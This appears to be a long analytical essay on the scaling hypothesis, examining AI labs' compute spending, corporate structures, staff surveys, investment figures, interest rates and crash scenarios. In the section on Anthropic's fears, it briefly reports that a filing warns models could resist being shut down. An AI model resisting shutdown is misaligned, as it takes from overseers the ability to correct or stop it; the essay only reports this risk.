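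Fear of Google can't explain that timing by itself, because OpenAI's founders already had that fear when they chose to be a nonprofit. Their estimate of the compute they needed had changed since then. They also tried to secure chips early, as the explanation predicts. Sutskever wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras, and Brockman and Musk discussed a merger with Cerebras.

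There are reasons for caution. OpenAI released these emails to answer a lawsuit in which Musk objected to its becoming a business, so it had a reason to show that it needed the money. Sutskever and Brockman also admitted during the negotiations that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Musk reached the same conclusion about money mainly by looking at the competition. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at 0% without a dramatic change, and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

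Believing in compute did not tell OpenAI what to spend it on. The 2017 updates are mostly about the video game Dota 2, a robot hand, and agents that learn by competing with one another, which Sutskever called a key path to AGI. Language models hardly appear. He also predicted that within three years robotics would be completely solved, AI would prove a long-standing theorem, and AI would consistently win programming competitions. All of this was too early. So was the budget, to judge by current spending. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. (Sutskever was counting the purchase of hardware, while much of Anthropic's spending is rent.)

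### How the other labs compare

Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's difficulties and chose a corporate form that could take investment from the start. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors. The founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors therefore supply capital without gaining control, much as OpenAI had wanted in 2017.

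Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams never needed a new legal structure to raise money, because their parent companies have large profits. The Chinese lab DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its chips. The labs that changed or invented legal forms were the ones without a rich parent. This pattern fits the scaling hypothesis, but it also fits any other reason for needing a great deal of money.

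Anthropic raised capital ahead of revenue. According to Inc. Russia, the venture fund Menlo Ventures first invested in 2023, when Anthropic had no revenue and no product, and even in 2025 the company spent $7.33 billion on computing against $4.6 billion of revenue. In the first half of 2026, however, its revenue of $16.3 billion exceeded its computing bill of $8.9 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice the company's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace.

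Amodei's belief in scaling led him to want more compute, but expected revenue limited how much he would buy. He told Patel in early 2026 that he could order a trillion dollars' worth for the following year, but that Anthropic would go bankrupt if its revenue fell even moderately short of that.

Buying chips early is not always a sign of belief in the hypothesis either. Meta had a large stock of them when the race in language models began, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Patel in 2024 that he had ordered them because Meta had run short while building a recommendation system for its short videos to compete with TikTok. He ordered enough to catch up, then doubled the order so that Meta would be ready for the next surprise.

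The preference for one general model is clearest at Google. It moved its two AI labs from a wide range of projects to a single family of models, Gemini, which handles text, pictures, sound and code. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021 and put most of its effort into general language models. But Google DeepMind has kept building specialised systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

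This mixture matches how co-founder Demis Hassabis has described Google DeepMind's effort, as about half scaling and half innovation. In December 2025, he argued that labs must push the scaling of current systems as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. He guessed, though, that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary.

Labs also use their models for research, and Anthropic has published the most detail. In a company survey, its staff reported using its model Claude in 60% of their work. Later, by August 2026, its employees' agents were working about six hours for every human hour, and 19 hours in the research teams, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Code changes per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026. These figures measure activity rather than progress, and any software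 company would use a programming tool that worked.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making "closing the loop" the core of Anthropic's business, which means using AI to build better AI that then builds still better AI. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that saw its models only as products would have little reason to make its future depend on this.

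### Branwen's account, six years later

Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* explains the leading labs' conduct by whether they believed in scaling. It argues that OpenAI was making a start-up's bet on a truth that its rivals had overlooked. OpenAI needed money for compute and had no patron like Google, so it had to change its corporate form. If the bet succeeded, each impressive result would attract the funding for a larger model.

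Google Brain and DeepMind, then separate labs, had the chips, budgets and people to build something like GPT-3, but Branwen thought they lacked the conviction. He thought Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on something so speculative, and that DeepMind expected to discover the parts of intelligence one at a time. As evidence, he pointed out that five months after GPT-3 nobody else had trained a comparable model with even a tenth as many parameters.

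The emails that OpenAI later released support his account of the lab, which he wrote without having seen them. But his essay also gives a different explanation that requires much less belief in the hypothesis. He wrote that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind by DeepMind's own methods, so it would have nothing to regret if the bet failed. If the usual approach would certainly leave a small competitor behind, it may sensibly choose another that it thinks will probably fail.

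Branwen did much worse at predicting what the other labs would do. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy after GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He expected OpenAI's competitors to be too set in their ways to try to overtake it until it was too late. By the time of his follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Branwen, 2022), several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, and both Google labs were prioritising scaling. In 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes" to the original essay, beside his question about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

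In the follow-up, Branwen also wrongly predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a later note, Branwen calls this his most important mistake and compares ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and build a competitor. That also ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model for games, robots and conversation, which Branwen had expected DeepMind to scale up.

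ChatGPT gave Google little new evidence about scaling. Branwen describes it as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page. But it showed that a very large number of people wanted to use a chatbot and might use one instead of Google. So belief in scaling explains OpenAI's decision to move first much better than it explains Google's speed in 2023.

DeepMind's later history also weakens Branwen's claim that the lab held back from scaling because it did not believe in the hypothesis. If Hassabis still expects to need a breakthrough or two, DeepMind did not have to accept the strong scaling hypothesis before it started scaling. It only had to think that scale was a large part of the answer, or that it was too risky to leave the experiment to someone else.

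### What Anthropic's staff expect

Leaders who are raising money have a reason to sound confident, so their employees' views are a useful check. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared a survey of Anthropic's staff with one of the American public. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

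The surveys covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. In a further survey of 7,613 adults in September, the public's figure for a Nobel-level discovery was 44%.

The two groups mostly agreed about what AI can already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each thought a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten of the staff expected a system to be able to do this by the end of 2027, compared with 38% of the public. The groups therefore disagreed about the pace of improvement, as people who believe in scaling and people who don't would be expected to.

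Familiarity with AI explains some of the gap between what Anthropic's staff and the American public expect of AI. The survey listed eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who had never tried AI tools, 28% thought AI would be able to do at least seven of them by 2030, compared with 56% of those who regularly used AI at work and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Even if regular use caused the whole difference between the two groups of Americans, it would account for only 28 of the 68 points between the staff and the Americans who had never tried AI.

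The staff also have a conflict of interest, as TecnoAndroid points out, because the value of an AI company depends on what people expect AI to do. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join such a company. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the leaders tell investors one thing while everyone inside believes another.

The survey answers are weaker evidence of belief in scaling in particular. The questions were about what AI will do, and someone who expected a series of brilliant inventions could have given the same answers. The most relevant answer is in IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, which reports that the median member of staff expected AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. If most of the staff think that, Anthropic's plan to automate its own research is more than a pitch to investors.

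### Rival explanations

Other motives could produce much of the same conduct. This table lists what each explanation predicts more strongly than the others do.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Belief in scaling | Labs put compute into research even while paying customers are waiting |
| Customer demand | Most compute goes to serving customers, and spending follows sales |
| Fear of losing a winner-takes-all market | Spending follows rivals' spending, and slows if several companies can share the market |
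| The need to impress investors | Labs are more confident in public than in private, and avoid commitments that would be costly to keep |
| Imitation | Labs change direction after a rival's success, even when it adds little scientific evidence |
| Cheap capital | Spending falls when interest rates rise |

Anthropic's filing gives the best data on how a lab divides its compute. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers, at most 7% to free use, and at least 66% to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The share for paying customers fell from up to 44% a year earlier, even though revenue grew fourteenfold.

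Anthropic did this while it was short of compute. According to the filing, customer demand consistently exceeded what the company could supply. It brought in $16.29 billion on $2.38 billion of serving costs, or about $6.80 per dollar. New customers might have paid less than existing ones, and Anthropic could not have moved every chip from research to serving customers. But even at a quarter of the average rate, moving $1 billion of compute from research to customers would have brought in $1.7 billion. If Anthropic had wanted only to meet current demand, it would have moved more compute to customers.

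OpenAI showed a similar pattern earlier. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and about $2 billion on running its models for users. Most of the research compute went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of the models it sold.

These figures show that current demand isn't the whole explanation, but future demand may explain the rest. Customers pay Anthropic partly because its models are among the best, and it would lose them if the models stopped improving. What Anthropic counts as research also includes Claude's work for its sales and legal teams, and the filing doesn't show how Anthropic will divide the capacity it has ordered. Matt Murphy, the Menlo Ventures partner who led its investment in Anthropic, thinks customers could use that capacity. Inc. Russia quotes him as arguing that the market is short of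 compute rather than intelligence, so even a 20% to 30% slowdown in the improvement of frontier models would not change its economics. The shortage of compute is real, though Murphy has a financial interest in the argument because his fund owns a stake in Anthropic worth about $14 billion.

Customers have partly taken over from investors in paying for research. In 2025 Anthropic's revenue did not cover its computing bill. In the first half of 2026 it had about $13.9 billion left after serving its customers, more than twice what it spent on compute for research. But customer demand doesn't explain why research gets so much of the compute.

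In a winner-takes-all market, a company may spend heavily on something it thinks will probably fail. If the market is worth V and the spending raises the company's chance of keeping it by p, then spending up to p × V is justified. For a market worth $2 trillion, raising that chance by 10 percentage points justifies spending up to $200 billion. Heavy spending is therefore evidence about p × V but not about p alone. A lab's leaders could think scaling is unlikely to reach human level and still spend as much as leaders who expect it to.

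Executives at the largest companies talk this way. Pichai told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than that of investing too much, and that Google would have other uses for the infrastructure. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow. Neither argument requires the strong scaling hypothesis to be true.

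The market does not look much like one that a single company will win. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* lists the signs that worry investors: rival models are becoming more alike, the price of a given level of ability has collapsed since 2023, and customers on some platforms can switch models with almost no effort. Morningstar still expects lasting advantages from customer data, training experience and bulk discounts on compute, but it attributes them to the leading labs, not to a single winner. If the labs were racing only for a monopoly on today's products, these signs should have made them more careful. Yet Josh You's figures show Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

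The labs may be racing to build a product that doesn't exist yet. Altman's email of 2015 and Musk's of 2018 were about who would build AGI, not who would win the most customers. Fear that a rival will build it first depends on believing that someone will succeed soon. For OpenAI and Anthropic, then, this fear comes partly from believing in scaling, whereas Google and Meta also have existing businesses to protect.

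OpenAI was a nonprofit with no investors in 2017, so the need to impress investors can't explain what Sutskever told Musk in private that year, although Musk was its main donor and Sutskever was asking him for money. That explanation also fits badly with Anthropic's contracts. According to Inc. Russia, a draft of the filing showed that Anthropic must pay for about 80% of its committed computing capacity even if it doesn't use it. A company that only wanted to look ambitious could have announced larger deals that were easier to leave.

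The public filing is also less dramatic than one would expect if belief in AGI were mainly a sales pitch. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tries to sound as normal as possible and plays down both the dangers of AI and what it would give up for safety. But companies can be sued for overstating their prospects in such a filing, so Anthropic had reason to be cautious whatever it believed about AGI. It still makes some large claims. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* quotes an estimate that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, which Anthropic presents as its opportunity. Cabot Wealth finds the filing's customer stories impressive in software and the life sciences but not in most other industries. Anthropic's commitments would be hard to justify if one judged its market by its present customers.

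Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the clearest case of imitation, because the science had changed little. The response to GPT-3 is harder to classify. Other labs copied OpenAI because GPT-3 succeeded, but its success was also good evidence that scaling worked, so a lab that weighed the evidence carefully would have done the same.

Cheap capital is a poor explanation for the labs' spending. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% in 2023. In May 2022, Branwen noted that venture funding was drying up, listed this among the things that might stop scaling, and congratulated Anthropic on having raised its money in time. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, when borrowing was expensive, and the fourfold annual growth came afterwards. Capital has been plentiful for AI companies in particular, but that is because investors have become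 optimistic about AI.

### The lab that fears what it builds

Anthropic's founders thought that scaling would produce very powerful AI and that such AI could be extremely dangerous. That would seem to be a reason not to scale AI, yet the founders started a company to do it. CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company warns in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of the possibility that models will resist being shut down. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the AI's abilities could outpace safety.

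The usual defence, which Altman gave in a 2015 email, is that if someone is going to build the technology anyway, it is better for careful people to do it first. Belief in scaling strengthens this argument, because if human-level AI mostly requires chips and money, another lab will take the place of any that stops. If it required a rare insight instead, the few people who had that insight could keep it to themselves.

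But every lab can use this argument about every other lab, so they may all race even if they would all prefer to go slowly. A company that cared only about profit would behave in much the same way. A worried lab, unlike one that cared only about profit, should welcome rules that bind everyone, even if they cost it money. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. That is consistent with the defence, but it would also suit a company that expected no industry-wide agreement to slow down.

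### Labs without enough chips

United States export controls have restricted Chinese labs' access to the best chips since October 2022. If belief in scaling drives the labs' conduct, the Chinese ones should use the compute they have more efficiently and try to get more. They should be content with less if they had concluded that scale was overrated.

Chinese labs also want more compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek became famous for training its models unusually cheaply, yet in its December 2025 report on V3.2 it attributed the model's narrower knowledge to its smaller training compute and promised to scale up pretraining. Morningstar attributes the strong performance of Chinese models to efficient algorithms and to learning from the outputs of American models. Neither method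 suggests that the labs consider compute unimportant, and learning from American models depends on someone else having already scaled them up.

In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to its next generation of research, while delivering products took up most of his own team's compute. This complicates the evidence from Anthropic's accounts, because a lab can believe in scaling and still use most of its compute for customers if it has too little of it and a parent company with services to sell. A large research share is therefore good evidence of a lab's priorities, but a small share may only reflect a shortage of compute.

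### The people who left

Two of the best-known researchers in the field have started companies based on the view that scaling up current methods is not enough. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which is developing his world models.

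SSI had raised about $3 billion by late 2025, and AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026, both without a product. So a lab that raises capital far ahead of revenue need not believe in scaling. It may believe only that human-level AI is possible and very valuable, and investors seem willing to back more than one way of getting there.

SSI and the large labs spend their money differently. Sutskever argued in his November 2025 interview that SSI's compute for research was not as far behind as it seemed, because the large labs use so much of theirs to serve customers. Anthropic's accounts make that hard to accept for 2026. Its compute for research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion in the first half of that year, about twice everything SSI was known to have raised when he spoke. Sutskever also made a better argument, that a lab doesn't need the largest possible computer to find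 out whether a new idea works. Someone who thinks ideas are the bottleneck should therefore spend money on testing them rather than on building the largest computer.

LeCun's case shows that a lab's conduct depends on the beliefs of whoever controls its budget, which at Meta was Zuckerberg. LeCun doubted for years that language models would reach human level, but Meta kept building larger ones while he was its chief AI scientist. He had to leave to run a lab based on his own view.

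Sutskever's career is the closest thing to a test of this explanation, because he changed his mind twice. In 2016 he thought that the field mainly lacked ideas and that large clusters, though worth having, mattered less. In 2017 he decided that hardware came first, and within weeks OpenAI was planning a new legal form to pay for it. By late 2025 he again thought ideas were scarce, and he was running a small lab, SSI, with no product. The second change is weaker evidence, since he left OpenAI after helping to remove Altman as chief executive for a few days in 2023, and SSI's founding statement was about safety and commercial pressure rather than the limits of scaling.

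## What investment and share prices can show

Most of the money for AI comes from people outside the labs. AI is a bubble if these investors have paid more than they will ever get back, and the scaling hypothesis could be true or false whether or not that is so. Yet commentators often treat a rise in AI shares as proof that human-level AI is close, and a fall as proof that scaling has failed.

| | Investors make money | Investors lose money |
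|---|---|---|
| **The hypothesis is true** | One lab reaches human-level AI by scaling and stays far enough ahead to charge for it | Several labs reach it together, and competition pushes prices down to the cost of running the models |
| **The hypothesis is false** | Models stall below human level but sell well as tools for office work | Models stall, customers won't pay for more, and data centres stand idle |

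Fibre-optic cable is the usual example of investors losing money on a technology that worked. In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid far more of it than their customers then needed. They were right that internet traffic would grow enormously, but many of their investors still lost heavily. The scaling hypothesis makes a similar outcome for AI more likely in one respect, because if anyone with enough chips can reach human-level AI, no company can easily keep it to itself.

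Shares can also do well even if the hypothesis is false. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Pricing Transformative AI* that AI companies could become very profitable by doing people's work at slightly lower cost, without much effect on economic growth. Investors who sell before a disappointment can make money whatever the models turn out to be capable of.

Share prices fell in the autumn of 2026 even as AI's abilities grew. AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, yet an index of chip-related shares fell 27% between early October and mid-November, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. In Bank of America's survey of fund managers from 6 to 12 November, those who thought companies were investing too much outnumbered those who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that 34% named an AI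 bubble as the biggest risk, up from 23% a month earlier.

In the same survey, 52% expected at least one of the largest data-centre builders to announce a spending cut within six months, compared with 30% in October. Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* notes that the answers may reflect doubts about share prices and the amount of spending more than a loss of faith in the technology. Even a manager who was certain that scaling leads to human-level AI could have given all of these answers.

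### The boom that would justify the spending

Some economists have tried to work out what the people funding AI must expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending of the five firms | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
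| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | – |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Other forecasts are close to these. Morgan Stanley expected more than $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*.

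Wachter and Wachter assume that the firms are not wasting their money, and ask how much more productive AI must have become for the spending to break even. The calculation has three steps:

1. AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what had worn out or become obsolete, the firms owned $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of it.
2. If the AI sector becomes *m* times as productive, it pays to own *m* times as much equipment. In the first year the firms buy enough to get from what is left of the old stock to the new one, and in each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new stock.
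3. Over four years this costs $620 billion × (1.75*m* − 0.75). The spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, which makes *m* about 2.7.

Wachter and Wachter then suppose that a further boom of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in each of 2029 and 2030. AI made up about 3% of the economy before the first boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP. Each further boom would also multiply AI's output by 2.7.

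| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | AI's share of the economy | Total addition to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5 percentage points |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20 percentage points |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58 percentage points |

Only the 5-point figure comes from the investment data. The higher figures depend on the 50% chance, which Wachter and Wachter chose because it expresses the greatest possible uncertainty, and on the assumption that later booms would be as big as the first. If the equipment loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25%, the range becomes 7 to 72 points.

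Even the 5 points reflect what managers believe rather than what has happened, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. Managers may all be too optimistic, as they were about fibre. Each may also be building for a market that only one can win, in which case their combined spending overstates what any of them thinks AI can do. To check this, the paper repeats the calculation for each firm as if that firm expected to be the only survivor. The required boom is still large, from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

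The boom has not yet appeared in productivity statistics. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on American productivity growth still looks small, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. Companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so the managers could still be right, but the statistics don't yet support their view.

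### $667 billion a year

In July 2026 the same figures became the basis for a simpler argument, that the five firms must expect human-level AI soon. It goes as follows:

1. Of the $2.45 trillion of equipment that the firms buy from 2024 to 2027, about $0.8 trillion will have worn out or become obsolete by the end. That leaves $1.67 trillion.
2. The remaining equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, or $417 billion.
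3. Shareholders want a return of 15% on it, or $250 billion.
4. The firms therefore need about $667 billion a year from AI after paying their running costs.
5. Most of this has to come from employers who save on labour. If the firms keep a third of the savings, employers must save $2 trillion a year. That is 24% of the roughly $8.5 trillion that US employers pay for work AI could help with.

The arithmetic is sound, but investors could bet this much on such large savings without expecting human-level AI. To save 24% of the cost of office work, AI has to save each worker about two hours in an eight-hour day. That would be an extraordinary commercial success, but a tool could do it without being able to do nearly all intellectual work. In Wachter and Wachter's own model, the moderate scenario, in which AI ends up as 8% of the economy, justifies all the spending up to 2027.

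The target is also less demanding than it looks. The firms have customers outside the United States, and they use some of the equipment for advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services. If they had kept spending at the 2022 rate, they would have spent $620 billion over the four years, a quarter of the total. With a required return of 8% and equipment that loses 15% of its value a year, they would need a little under $500 billion. Of the total spending, $1.09 trillion is an estimate for 2027, for which none of the firms had issued formal spending plans when Wachter and Wachter wrote, and a firm that decides year by year can stop if the results disappoint.

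The argument depends most on the share of the savings that the firms keep. If competition left them with a tenth instead of a third, employers would have to save $6.7 trillion, or nearly four-fifths of what they pay for that work. Only something close to human-level AI could do that. So the spending would imply a belief in human-level AI if the firms expected to keep very little of the value they create, but then they would have good reason not to invest.

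If the firms expected human-level AI within a few years, they arguably should be spending more. Amodei has described millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this would amount to about three further booms, one more than in their most extreme scenario. Shortages of chips and electricity may explain part of the shortfall in spending, but current spending is at least as consistent with a belief in a very useful product as with Amodei's forecast.

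### Interest rates as a forecast

Share prices are hard to interpret because they depend on which companies win. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at real interest rates instead, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way lenders become scarcer, and borrowers have to pay more. In its simplest form the relationship is

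r = ρ + x + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, raises the interest rate by 28 percentage points. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by one point.

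In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. In a forum post before the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

The main objection is that nobody can profit by correcting the market on this question. Traders remove ordinary mispricing because they make money by doing so, but according to *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a bet on short timelines ties up an investor's money until the investor is either dead or too rich for the money to matter. A sensible person who expected either outcome would spend more now, but no individual can spend enough to move the interest rate of a whole economy.

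Even the direction of the effect on interest rates is uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which transformative AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. The safe rate falls because investors put a higher value on safety, and the extra return they demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. In Wachter and Wachter's model the safe rate rises, but only by about half a percentage point, because greater uncertainty offsets most of the effect of faster growth. A rise that small would be easy to miss among the other changes in interest rates.

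Andrews and Farboodi looked for the effect directly and found that yields on US government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. By Chow and colleagues' logic, the fall suggests investors came to expect slower growth, a smaller chance of extinction, or both. This is an odd response to evidence that AI was improving, unless investors had expected even better models. But the average covers only 15 release dates, and other news may have moved yields on some of them.

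The 30-year real rate was 1.6% in May 2023, which *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited as evidence that human-level AI was far off. By 23 November 2026 the rate had risen to 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). Anyone who accepted the 2023 argument should count the rise as some evidence that human-level AI is nearer. But if γ is 1 and AI caused the whole rise, investors expect only about 1.6 percentage points of extra growth a year, far below the 28 in the example.

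AI probably didn't cause the whole increase, either. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributes November's rise in yields to fears that the Federal Reserve would raise rates to slow inflation. Yields had fallen in October, when investors sold AI shares and bought safe bonds. That fall also fits Chow and colleagues' theory, which predicts lower yields if investors become less hopeful about AI. In January 2000, when few investors can have been expecting human-level AI, the 10-year real rate was 4.41%, higher than at any time in 2026.

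### From profits back to the two premises

Investment and share prices reflect expectations about profit. To predict a company's profit from the scaling hypothesis, an investor also has to estimate how much scale is enough, when anyone will be able to afford it, which company will get there first, how much it can charge and what governments will allow. A share price combines all these guesses into one number, so we can't tell from a fall in the price which guess changed.

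Investors also act for reasons other than their view of scaling. A fund manager may buy a share because rivals own it, and a technology company may build data centres because it fears losing its existing business, as some of the labs' parent companies do. Few investors have seen unreleased models or the results of large training runs. Most of what they know about scaling comes from published results, so their confidence is largely based on evidence we already have, and we shouldn't count that evidence twice.

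Spending is evidence for the size premise only to the extent that it would be less likely if the premise were false. Suppose, for illustration, that spending on the present scale had a 90% chance of happening if the premise were true and a 60% chance if it were false. Someone who had given the premise a 50% chance should then raise that to 60% after seeing the spending. A bigger change is hard to justify, because useful tools and fear of rivals could produce much of the same spending even if the premise were false.

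Investment and share prices are even weaker evidence for substrate independence. A company that sells programming tools needs computers to be good at programming, but its profits this decade don't depend on whether some other human ability requires living tissue.

### What a crash would do to scaling

Investors' beliefs matter much more as a cause of scaling than as evidence for the hypothesis. Their money pays for compute, so a crash would slow scaling even if the hypothesis is true.

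The industry has become more exposed to one. Technology companies used to build data centres out of their own earnings, but *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports that spending now outpaces the cash coming in. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon issued nearly $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of 2025. Meta financed one $29 billion data-centre expansion with $26 billion of debt.

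Wachter and Wachter's figures allow a rough estimate of the damage from a crash. If the five firms owned $620 billion of equipment at the end of 2023 and their equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, they will own about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2026. If a crash then halved their yearly spending, it would return to the 2025 level of $381 billion.

| | Spending stays at $1,090 billion a year | Spending falls to $381 billion a year | Second as a share of first |
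|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | $2.2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 67% |
| End of 2028 | $2.7 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 54% |
| Eventually | $4.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 35% |

A crash of this size would stop the stock of equipment from growing but wouldn't shrink it. Compute would still increase somewhat, because each year's replacement chips do more computation per dollar than the ones they replace. After two years the labs would have about half the compute they would otherwise have had. Halving a training run's compute raises the reducible loss by about 11%, according to the Chinchilla formula.

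Epoch AI estimated that training compute grows fourfold a year and that algorithms improve threefold. At those rates, a hundredfold increase in the two combined takes 1.9 years. If a crash cut the growth of compute to twofold a year, the same increase would take 2.6 years, and if compute stopped growing, it would take 4.2 years. The last two figures are probably too low, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and a lab that runs out of money loses researchers as well as chips.

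A crash would hurt some labs more than others. Google can pay for a good deal of research with income from its other businesses, while a lab that relies on new investment might have to sell itself or close. The surviving labs could buy its chips cheaply and hire its staff, so the largest training runs might be affected less than the industry as a whole. They would have to put the chips to use quickly, because chips soon become obsolete, unlike unused fibre, which could stay in the ground for years until demand caught up.

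How long a crash lasted would also depend on the wider economy. The economist Furman (2026) is fairly reassuring about this in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, he estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to 0.6%. If both the buildout and the stock market boom ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is far from a recession. Furman warns that these estimates come from only one model. Wells describes a worse case, in which investors have to sell other assets to cover their losses and the damage spreads to pension funds and insurers.

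After a crash, slower progress caused by reduced compute could easily be mistaken for a failure of the size premise. Researchers could distinguish the two by judging new models against the compute labs actually used to train them, rather than the compute investors had once expected to fund.

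## Planning for human-level AI

A government, a school system or a lab's safety team can prepare for human-level AI without knowing which company will profit from it, but it has to decide what to have ready and by when. Planners who accept the scaling hypothesis can do this in four steps: project how much compute labs will have, estimate what models will be able to do with it, turn that estimate into a range of dates, and prepare for each ability before it arrives.

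### How much compute labs could have

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would rise from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030. If it only doubled each year, it would reach 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated from physical limits that labs could probably do training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and 400 times Grok 4's. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued that investment, data, hardware and energy could all keep growing exponentially until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a break in the trend are a change of mood among investors, tight regulation, shortages of chips or electricity, and AI taking over much of the research.

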